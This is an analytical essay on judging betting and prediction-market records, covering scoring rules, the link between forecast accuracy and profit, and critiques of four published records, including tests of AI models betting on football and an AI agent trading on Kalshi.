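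In the football match, the model gives the home team a 48% chance of winning, and the market's fair probability is 42.1%. If the home team wins, the model scores 0.270 and the market 0.335. If it doesn't, the model scores 0.230 and the market 0.177. The bettor records the difference for every match and averages it over the season. The market's score should use the fair probability, since the raw implied probabilities include the bookmaker's margin, which isn't part of the forecast.

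Small differences in these scores matter, but they take many events to detect. Suppose a model is exactly right on events with a true chance of about 50%, and the market is wrong by 5 points each time. The average difference in Brier score is only 0.0025, and the standard deviation per event is 0.05, so an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 2,500 events. A flat bet on each event at fair odds would reveal the edge after about 620. The scoring test takes longer because the model must be more accurate than the market to pass, whereas a profitable model only needs to add some information to the market's price.

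Scoring can use every event the model covers, so the result doesn't depend on which few events crossed the betting threshold. For example, at a threshold of 5%, the return on bets chosen by Data Golf's model fell from 2.6% in 2021 to 0.6% in 2022. But when Data Golf used all the available bets to estimate the best weights for its own odds and the bookmakers', its own odds received about half of the weight in both years.

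Both forecasts must also date from the same moment, so a forecast made on Monday should be scored against Monday's price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Kalshi prices at different times before events were decided. Some models were more accurate than the market well in advance, but prices reflected late news faster and were more accurate in the final hours. Comparing raw Brier scores from different sets of events is even less useful than comparing forecasts from different times, because a forecaster can get a good (low) score just by choosing easy events.

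### Why accuracy and profit come apart

According to Wunderlich and Memmert, a model that is no more accurate than the market can still make a profit because a bookmaker has to offer a price on every outcome, while a bettor can wait for prices that are too generous. *Sports forecasting* (Wunderlich, 2022) describes an extreme case, the "profitability paradox", in which two forecasters can each make money by betting against the other's odds.

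Two equally accurate forecasters can each expect to profit by betting at the other's odds. In a simple example, two matches each have a true home-win chance of 50%, and forecasters A and B both offer odds without a margin. A gives the first home team 45% and the second 50%, while B gives the first 50% and the second 45%, so they are equally accurate. B can back the first home team at A's odds of 2.22 and expect a profit of 11%, and A can do the same at B's odds in the second match. Each also makes one mistaken bet on an away team, but at fair odds of 2.00 that bet loses nothing on average.

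Wunderlich and Memmert also ran a simulation that varied the size of the bookmaker's errors, the size of the bettor's errors and the correlation between them. When both made equally large errors, the bettor profited in almost every setting. Returns fell as the errors became more correlated, since two forecasters who make the same mistakes have few disagreements worth betting on. Returns rose when both made larger errors. With all else equal, a more accurate bettor earned more.

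Their data from tennis, football and American football also show that random bets can look skilful. In women's tennis, more than 5% of random strategies returned at least 10% over 100 bets, or at least 15% over 50. The risk of this differed between the sports and seemed to depend on the bookmaker's margin and the number of outsiders. Wunderlich recommends that researchers who report betting returns also report how often random bets would have done as well.

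Gu and colleagues provide an exact formula for the relationship between accuracy and profit. Suppose a trader on a prediction market can buy at the price *q* and buys 2 × (*p* − *q*) contracts, so that the position grows with the gap. A negative number means buying No. The profit is 2(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *q*), and multiplying this out shows that it equals

[(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

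The part in square brackets is the score gap, the amount by which the forecaster's Brier score beats the market's. The last part is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. After subtracting what a large order loses to worsening prices, the full formula is:

profit = score gap + divergence − trading cost

The paper illustrates this with a forecast of 90%, a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%. The market is closer to the truth, with an average Brier score of 0.25 against the forecaster's 0.33, so the score gap is −0.08. The divergence is 0.4², or 0.16, and the formula gives an average profit of 0.08 before trading costs. The trade itself gives the same result, because the trader buys 0.8 contracts for 40 cents and collects 48 cents on average.

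If the price is 50 cents and the forecast is 90%, the true chance must be above 70%, halfway between them, for the forecaster to beat the market's Brier score. A bet at that price is profitable before costs if the true chance is above 50%. Beating the market's score is therefore enough for a profit before costs, but it isn't necessary.

Gu and colleagues prove that staking in this way is profitable in expectation when the forecast has the better expected score and the divergence covers the trading cost. Each proper scoring rule has its own version of the method. For log loss, the position is proportional to log *p* − log *q*, which grows more slowly with large gaps. They also prove that no essentially different staking method has the same guarantee. For a single yes-or-no contract, that result is modest because it amounts to betting on the side the forecaster favours. Stake size matters when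 there are many events or several outcomes.

For example, suppose a forecast gives three outcomes chances of 61%, 39% and 0%, their prices are 10, 89 and 1 cents, and their true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecast is bad, but it is closer to the true chances than the prices are. A rule that bets only on the outcome with the largest gap between forecast and price buys the first one at 10 cents and loses half its stake on average. A trader could have profited by betting against the second outcome, which was priced at 89 cents but had a true chance of 10%.

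Where there is a spread, the trader compares the forecast with the buying price on each side. In the Kalshi inflation market from the first section, with Yes at 32 cents and No at 72, the trader buys Yes if the forecast is above 32%, buys No if it is below 28%, and does nothing in between. Fees widen that range.

### Prophet Arena and average return

The AI models that Gu and colleagues tested come from work on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of how well language models forecast live prediction-market events. In the original study, Yang and colleagues gave each model the same news and prices and scored the models' forecasts for 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sports. They excluded forecasts made less than three hours before an event was decided.

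The paper measures profit by average return, which assumes a bettor spends one dollar on every contract. The bettor buys Yes if *p* divided by the Yes price is at least as large as (1 − *p*) divided by the No price, and buys No otherwise. Average return is the number of dollars returned per dollar spent, so 1.00 is break-even. GPT-5 had the best Brier score among five models the paper highlights, 0.184 against the market's 0.187, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Its average return was 0.943, a loss of 5.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 forecast slightly worse than Grok 4, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.189, but had a higher average return, 0.909 against 0.864.

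Average return includes a bet on every contract, with no minimum edge. If a model gives the inflation contract a 30% chance, neither Yes at 32 cents nor No at 72 cents is worth buying, but the measure still includes a bet on No, with an expected loss of about 3%. Every bet is also one dollar, whether the model's probability differs from the price by one point or thirty. The losses therefore show that these models could not profit by betting on everything, which is much harder than profiting by choosing when to bet.

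### Tests on 94,453 AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events from 18 entries, each a language model with a particular prompt. Every entry covered at least 600 settled events. The researchers simulated trades at the recorded buying and selling prices and assumed that the trades didn't move the market.

Five entries had significantly better Brier scores than the market: Gemini 3.1 Pro with two different prompts, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. All five made between 26% and 39% when they staked in proportion to the gap. The table shows three of them and two entries that forecast worse than the market. All figures are percentages of the money staked:

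| Entry | Score gap | Divergence | ROI, stakes proportional to the gap | ROI, equal stakes on every contract | ROI, only the largest gap in each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +2.2 | −19.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | +4.3 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 |
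| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | +32.0 | −5.5 | −0.9 | −29.5 |

GPT-5.5 is a real example of the paradox because it made money with forecasts no better than the market's. Its forecasts differed from the market's by enough to more than make up for their errors. Grok 4.5's forecasts differed from the market's by about as much but had larger errors, and it lost money. Claude Fable 5 was more accurate than the market but still lost 19.3% when it bet only on the largest gap in each event, a rule many value bettors would consider cautious.

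The returns are less certain than they look. The 95% interval for Gemini's 38.9% return runs from 27% to 51%, and the simulation bets the most money on the largest gaps between forecast and price, where often only small bets can be filled. Gu and colleagues also ran a small live test, which is better discussed with the other published records.

The paper's comparison with Kelly stakes is unreliable. Under its version of the Kelly criterion, 17 of the 18 entries lost the whole bankroll. But its formula for the stake, |*p* − *q*| / (1 − *q*), is correct only for Yes bets. For No bets, the denominator should be *q*. With a forecast of 80% and a price of 95 cents, the paper's formula gives a stake of three times the bankroll, using borrowed money. The correct stake is 16% of the bankroll.

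### Win rates at large gaps

Gu and colleagues also studied how the win rate changes with the size of the gap, using 12 older entries. Seven of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed most of their bets at small gaps. Their win rate fell from over 50% at small gaps to below 30% at gaps near 50 points, and they lost 8.6% on average with stakes based on log loss. The win rates of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed roughly flat over that range, and these two made 15.8% on average with stakes proportional to the gap.

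Any such fall in win rate is partly arithmetic, because a gap of 50 points is possible only if the contract costs 50 cents or less, so the break-even win rate falls as the gap grows. At gaps of 50 to 70 points, the seven weaker entries won 16.2% of their bets and lost 17.3% of their stakes. The two stronger entries won only slightly more of their bets, 17.6%, but made a profit of 25.8% of their stakes. A bettor who sorts a log by gap should therefore compare each group's win rate with its own average implied probability.

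The profits at very large gaps also came from few bets. Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026, when Yes cost 98 cents and No cost 5. The model had found that rainfall so far was well below the target, and that market prices implied a higher chance of more than three inches than of more than two, which is impossible. No won and paid 20 times its price. One bet like this can cancel out a long run of losses at similar odds.

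Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score to separate accuracy from the pattern of gaps between forecast and market price. The forecasters differed in how often they strayed far from the price and in how quickly their win rate fell when they did. When all four were less accurate than the market by the same amount and staked in proportion to the gap, they lost between 30% and 77%. The one that stayed closest to the market lost the most, because it had to be wrong very often on small gaps to reach the same poor score.

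The researchers generated these forecasts by leaning towards or away from the actual result, so the size of the returns is artificial. One of the forecasters that beat the market leaned the right way 99.9% of the time. The comparison between staking methods is more useful. Stakes proportional to the gap earned the most for all four forecasters when they beat the market. Stakes based on log loss lost the least when the forecasters trailed it, because they put less money on the largest gaps.

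## Four published betting records examined

The same questions apply to any betting record. What rule did the bettor use to choose bets, and how many of the bets were independent? How uncertain is the return, and how much of the profit came from a few bets? How many variants did the bettor try, and what evidence is there besides the profit? The four records below are a simulation with an error in its data, a backtest followed by real bets, a test of AI models on one football season, and a month of trading on Kalshi.

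### Tennis bets based on Wikipedia page views

Ramirez, Reade and Singleton (2023), in *Betting on a buzz*, used 10,522 women's matches from January 2015 to February 2020 to test whether bookmakers overlook sudden public interest in a tennis player. Their "buzz factor" divides a player's Wikipedia page views on the day before the match by the median daily figure for the past year, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the same number for the opponent. Clegg and Cartlidge give the example of Danielle Collins, who lost to Jelena Ostapenko in a semi-final at the 2018 Miami Open. Collins's page had 39,955 views the day before, against a usual 26.5, and Ostapenko's had 39, against a usual 27, so Collins's buzz factor was about 7.

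Players with more buzz than their opponents tended to lose, but they won more often than the odds implied. In the model fitted to matches up to the end of 2018, a buzz factor of 7 raises a player's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points. The rule placed a Kelly stake at Bet365 whenever the model probability exceeded the implied probability, and reset the bankroll to one unit before each bet. Over the next 14 months it returned 17.3% on 312 bets. A version that ignored the players' rankings returned 28.8% on 276 bets.

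These returns were far above the 3.6% to 4.4% that earlier tennis studies had reported, which is partly why Clegg and Cartlidge checked them. They wrote new code, ran it on the same data, and got the same bets and profits. But a graph of cumulative profit showed that nearly all of it came on March 22, 2019, when Polona Hercog beat Misaki Doi. The data listed Bet365's odds on Hercog as 5.50, but in a sample of 40 to 60 bookmakers the best odds were 2.10 and the average was 1.85. Without this bet, the two returns fell to −7.4% and −6.3%.

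Kelly staking greatly increased the error's effect on the results. The rule staked 39% of the bankroll on Hercog, compared with about 2% on a typical bet. The stake implies that the model gave her about a 50% chance, less than the 54% implied by the average odds, so the rule would not have bet on her at an ordinary price. The bet earned 1.7 units, while the other 311 bets lost 0.5 units in total. With flat stakes, the same error would have added only 1.4 percentage points to the ROI.

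The reported ROI of 17.3% was weak evidence even before anyone found the error. If the other 311 bets had equal stakes and odds near 2.00, the standard error was about 12.5 points, so the ROI was only 1.4 standard errors above zero. The Hercog bet alone would account for four-fifths of the variance.

Checking that no bookmaker's odds were higher than the best odds in the market would have caught the mistake. Clegg and Cartlidge now remove any match that fails this check, has missing values, or has best odds unusually far above the average.

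One version of the strategy was still profitable after the correction. It bet only on close matches, where the average odds gave each player between a 40% and a 60% chance, and its return fell from 29.4% to 12.4% on 262 bets. Only 0.2% of the random strategies that Clegg and Cartlidge simulated did as well, but random bets lose about 6.5% at the 7% margin on these matches, so beating them is easier than making a profit. The 12.4% return is about two standard errors above breaking even. Luck would produce a return that high about 2% of the time, or more often given the unequal stakes.

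The original paper also reported at least seven combinations of model, odds and type of match. A Bonferroni correction for seven tests lowers the significance limit to 0.7%. At that limit, the surviving strategy did significantly better than random betting but not significantly better than breaking even.

Clegg and Cartlidge extended the test to August 2023 and found no further profit after February 2020. When they refitted the model to the later matches, the effect of buzz fell from 0.009 to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.004 each time. They tentatively suggest that the market may have become more efficient. But the two estimates differ by only 1.4 times the standard error of their difference, so it is also possible that the effect was always small and the earlier estimate was too high.

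### Football bets against the average bookmaker

Kaunitz and colleagues bet when the best available odds were well above the average odds, under the nominal 5-point rule described earlier. They tested it in four stages, always with equal stakes of $50. The intervals below assume average odds of about 2.3, as in the two simulations:

| Stage | Period | Bets | Profit | ROI | Approximate 95% interval |
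|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds | January 2005 to June 2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% | 2.6% to 4.4% |
| Simulation at odds 1 to 5 hours before kick-off | September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% | 7% to 13% |
| Paper trading | March to April 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% | −6% to +17% |
| Real money | April to September 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 7.2% | −7% to +21% |

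The paper gives the real-money return as 8.5%, but a profit of $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 is a return of 7.2%. The 8.5% figure would be right if the average stake was about $42.50, which is possible because bookmakers cut some of the bets. The paper's combined return of 6.2% for the last two stages assumes full stakes.

The first simulation covers 56,435 bets, which is enough to rule out luck. Its return is probably a little inflated because Kaunitz and colleagues chose the threshold on the same matches, trying values from 1 to 10 points and keeping the one that combined a high profit with many bets. But the standard error of the return is only about half a point, so picking the best of ten thresholds could not have added much. The second simulation is a fairer test because it used later matches.

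More than half of the increase in the rule's return between the first and second simulations came from better prices on all bets, including those the rule would not have chosen. Random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3% in the first simulation and gained 0.2% in the second. The higher return therefore doesn't show that the rule had improved.

The long simulation also shows the optimizer's curse. After allowing for the margin, Kaunitz and colleagues expected 45.9% of the selected bets to win, but 44.4% did. Over this many bets, that 1.5-point gap is seven standard errors. If the bets had won as often as predicted, the ROI would have been about 7% instead of 3.5%. When one bookmaker's odds are far above the rest, some of the difference probably comes from information that the average doesn't yet reflect. A few of the prices may also have been recording errors like the one on Hercog,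 because a rule that always takes the highest of 32 prices will pick out any price that is wrongly high.

The return on the 672 paper and real-money bets is only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The earlier estimate that random bets had a one-in-eleven chance of doing as well is also uncertain, because Kaunitz and colleagues report the average loss from random betting as both 0.7% and $670, which is 2.0% of the money staked. If 0.7% is right, the chance is about one in eight.

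The profit was at least spread across many bets. With flat stakes and odds near 2.3, about 18 of the 306 winning bets would have had to lose to erase it. The other evidence is also stronger than for the tennis strategy, because the rule relies on average odds being accurate, which ten years of past results supported.

### Bookmaker limits on winning accounts

Bookmakers refused or limited many of the real-money bets, as mentioned earlier, and held others for manual inspection. Kaunitz and colleagues show four examples of limits on their $50 bets:

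| Bookmaker | Largest stake accepted |
|---|---|
| William Hill | 2,428 yen, about $24 |
| Interwetten | $11.11 |
| Betway | $10.45 |
| Sportingbet | $1.25 |

The four bookmakers accepted about $47 of the $200. At an ROI of 7.2%, a $50 bet earns $3.60 on average, while an average-sized bet in the table earns 85 cents. Someone also had to watch the screen and place each bet by hand, so the strategy was no longer worth running, and Kaunitz and colleagues stopped. Another bookmaker, Doxxbet, closed its website while it still held 90 euros of their money.

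The bookmakers acted before the results were statistically significant. The total profit was under $1,000, spread across several companies, so their decisions can hardly have rested on profit alone. They may have noticed that the account bet only when their odds differed markedly from other bookmakers' odds. A bookmaker can see that pattern after a few dozen bets, for the same reason that closing line value takes fewer bets to measure than profit.

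Kaunitz and colleagues call the market "rigged" because bookmakers advertise odds to everyone and then withdraw them from customers who win. They compare this to bait advertising, in which a shop promotes goods it doesn't intend to sell, and want governments either to ban the practice or to make bookmakers disclose it. A bookmaker could reply that it offers prices to recreational customers and can't afford to serve people who bet only on its mistakes, but that doesn't explain why it shouldn't have to disclose the practice.

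Because of these limits, a real edge may earn very little money. A tipster's record can be accurate even if customers will soon be unable to get the same odds, and a backtest that assumes unlimited stakes doesn't account for the limits at all. Betting exchanges and prediction markets have less reason to exclude winners because customers there bet against each other. The practical limit there is the amount on offer at a good price.

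### Five AI models in one Premier League season

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, asked five AI models to bet their way through the 2023–24 Premier League season. Each model received £220, historical results, player statistics and past odds, and had to write its own forecasting software and staking rules. On each of 120 matchdays it saw the closing odds, with a margin of about 5.3%, and could bet on the result or on whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, though a penny was enough. Each model played the season five times:

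| Model | Average change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Average bets per run | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

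The paper calls these returns ROI, but they are changes in the bankroll, so they depend heavily on stake sizes. Software failures also affected them. In one Kimi K2.5 run, a garbled command staked 98% of the remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton.

Three of the 25 runs ended in profit. The best one, by GPT-5.4, staked 8% of its bankroll on each bet. After ten losses in a row, it put £8.64 on Aston Villa to win at Arsenal at odds of 10.00 and collected £86.40. The £77.76 profit on that bet was larger than the £75 profit for the whole season. The win also increased later stakes, which were a share of the bankroll, and without it the run would have ended about 22% down.

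The 25 runs are not independent, because they all bet on the same 380 matches at the same odds. If five runs all back Burnley and Burnley lose, that is one result counted five times. Repeating a run shows how much the outcome depends on the software the model happens to write, but it doesn't reduce the luck in the match results. By the formula for linked bets, five runs whose returns have a correlation of 0.5 contain as much information as 1.7 independent runs.

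Every run covered this season, which had 82 draws, compared with about 97 in a typical season. At odds of 3.70, backing the draw in every match would have lost 20% in a season with 82 draws and 6% in one with 97. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's probabilities for draws or outsiders were consistently wrong, so much of the loss may have come from a bias that was unusually expensive that year.

Grady and colleagues acknowledge that combining the five runs overstates the statistical significance of differences between models. Even with the runs combined, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly. The researchers also ran a bootstrap for Claude Opus 4.6, drawing one of its five runs and then resampling that run's matchdays. About a third of the simulated seasons made a profit. Every resample comes from 2023–24, so the bootstrap can't show how the model would do in a season with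 different promoted teams or more draws.

Most models tested their strategies on past seasons before betting and often found a profit, but these backtests were a poor guide to how the bets would do. The best Claude Opus 4.6 run's backtest showed a return of 9,858% because the software had adjusted its probabilities using the same matches it was tested on. Seven of the 25 runs had this kind of data leak. The Opus run still made 21.5% when it bet, which Grady and colleagues attribute to its small stakes.

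The forecasts are better evidence than the returns. All five models had a worse log loss than the market on the bets they placed. For the two best models, the gap was 0.016, which could be noise. It is about one standard error for a single run of 115 bets if the model and the market typically differ by 8 percentage points. The other gaps are three to five times as large. Some of these gaps came from obvious errors about promoted teams. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions, when the odds implied 12.5%. It placed three bets on the match and lost £28 of its £220 on the first day.

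A GPT-5.4 run compared its log loss of 0.974 with the market's 0.971, concluded that it had no edge, and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays. That was probably its best option, although it would look like a failure in a ranking by profit.

The results may also have been in the models' training data, because the season ended before the training cutoff. One GPT-5.4 run included a note about remembering Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley, but still followed its statistical model. Grady and colleagues found no sign that the models used such information to bet. Doing so would have raised the returns, so it can't explain the losses.

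A human specialist with two years' experience of football models had a week to build one. The specialist tried around 260 variables, kept fewer than ten, and finished 5.1% up on 39 bets. The specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on those bets, so the profit is little evidence of skill. A version of the Dixon and Coles goal-scoring model lost 15.4%, a smaller loss than three of the five AI models made.

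These losses come from AI models of early 2026, and newer ones have since done better at a different task. In the simulations by Gu and colleagues described earlier, models only had to give a probability, and a fixed formula set the stakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast better than the market and made money. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the successors to two of the models in the table, returned 4.8% and −1.4%, neither clearly different from zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 27.9% or 38.9% in those simulations, depending on the prompt, but lost 66% of its bankroll when it had to write the software and choose the stakes. The result of a single test of an AI bettor may therefore depend more on the set-up than on the model's ability to forecast.

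### 26 days of trading on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and estimated probabilities for markets due to close in 2 to 14 days. The software then set a target position in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price, and bought or sold contracts to reach it. It stopped trading three hours before an event was decided, and it skipped markets on whether someone would say a particular word, because language models had forecast those badly in earlier tests.

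The agent made 1,605 forecasts and placed 396 orders, of which 236 were filled, in 129 markets. The account grew from $200 to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a gain of 80.3%. As in the football test, the paper calls this ROI, although it is bankroll growth. The agent bought and sold 2,657 contracts, each for less than a dollar, so the profit was at least 6% of the money traded. That percentage was probably well below 80%, because the agent reused the money from positions it had closed.

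The win rate was 50.9%, which means little without the prices paid.

A few trades account for most of the profit. Without the best three and the worst three, the return falls to 24.2%. If that figure is also a share of the original $200, the six trades together made about $112 of the $161 profit. A buyer can lose only the stake but can win many times as much, so removing equal numbers of the best and worst trades usually removes more profit than loss, even for a trader with a real edge. The trimmed return shows how concentrated the profit was, but it isn't a better estimate of the long-run return.

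The paper reports an annualized Sharpe ratio, which compares average daily profit with its day-to-day variation, of 3.35. That would be excellent over several years, but over 26 days the average daily profit is only about 0.9 standard errors above zero (3.35 × √(26/365) ≈ 0.89). The usual formula gives a 90% interval for the ratio of roughly −3 to +10. The paper's interval, 0.90 to 6.12, is much narrower and looks too optimistic for so few days.

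The best evidence of skill is in the reasons the agent wrote down for two trades before the results were known. One market asked whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. Yes cost 66 cents on April 22. The agent noticed that the order in the news had been signed on April 18, one day too early to count, and cut its probability of Yes to 31%. It bought 35 No contracts at 37 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23 on the market overall.

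The other market asked whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, so Yes cost 12 cents. The agent had been betting on No, but switched to Yes after working out that the official figure was measured at 7 a.m. on Friday, before the release could show up. It bought 81 Yes contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75. After losses on its earlier trades, its net profit on the market was $45.65.

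In both cases the agent found a specific detail that the price seemed to have missed, which is more convincing than profit alone. But Gu and colleagues picked these examples from a larger set of trades. The oil trades took place between March 28 and 31, before the stated start of the run, so it is unclear whether they count towards the $160.67. If they do, the oil market accounted for 28% of the profit.

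The researchers also excluded a market on which AI model would be ranked top at the end of April, because its rules didn't specify whose ranking would count. The reason is sensible, but the paper lists this exclusion separately from the rules fixed in advance and doesn't state when the researchers decided on it. In a record this small, dropping one market after the result is known could change the return noticeably. The paper includes the trading history, so a reader could check this.

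The paper reports only one live run, so there was no obvious search through many versions. But only two of the 12 older models made money in the paper's simulations, and Gemini 3 was one of them. If the researchers chose it for that reason, its simulated profit is probably too high. The live trades don't have this problem because they are new data.

Gu and colleagues say they wanted to see whether their method could cope with spreads, fees and unfilled orders. They were not trying to prove a reliable profit, which they call "impossible for us given both our resource and legal constraints", though elsewhere they describe the returns as very encouraging. The trial supports the claim that the method could cope with a $200 account, but it can't show what would happen with larger sums, since 40% of even these small orders were not filled. One of the five authors works for Kalshi's research arm.

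### The four records side by side

The table shows each record's own measure of return. The first two are profits as a share of the money staked, and the last two are changes in the bankroll, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| | Tennis: Ramirez and colleagues | Football: Kaunitz and colleagues | AI models: Grady and colleagues | Kalshi: Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Kelly stake when a model using page views beats Bet365's price | $50 when the best odds are far enough above the average | Each model wrote its own | Position proportional to the gap between forecast and price |
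| Money | Simulated | Real for the last 265 bets | Simulated | Real |
| Amount of evidence | 312 bets | 56,435 and 6,994 simulated bets, then 672 paper and real ones | 25 runs of one season | 236 filled orders in 129 markets |
| Reported result | +17.3% | +3.5% and +9.9% simulated, then +6.2% | −7.9% to −89.6% on average | +80.3% |
| Uncertainty | 1.4 standard errors above zero, before the correction | 1.4 standard errors above zero for the 672 bets, far more for the simulations | All runs share the luck of one season | About 0.9 standard errors above zero |
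| Concentration | One wrong price supplied all the profit | Spread over many bets | One bet supplied the best run's profit | Six trades supplied about 70% of the profit |
| Variants tried | At least seven | Thresholds from 1 to 10 points | Five models, five runs each | One live run reported |
| Other evidence | Page views predicted bookmakers' errors before 2020 but not after | Average odds predicted 479,440 results well, and bookmakers limited the account | Forecasts scored worse than the market | Written reasons for two trades, and profitable simulations |
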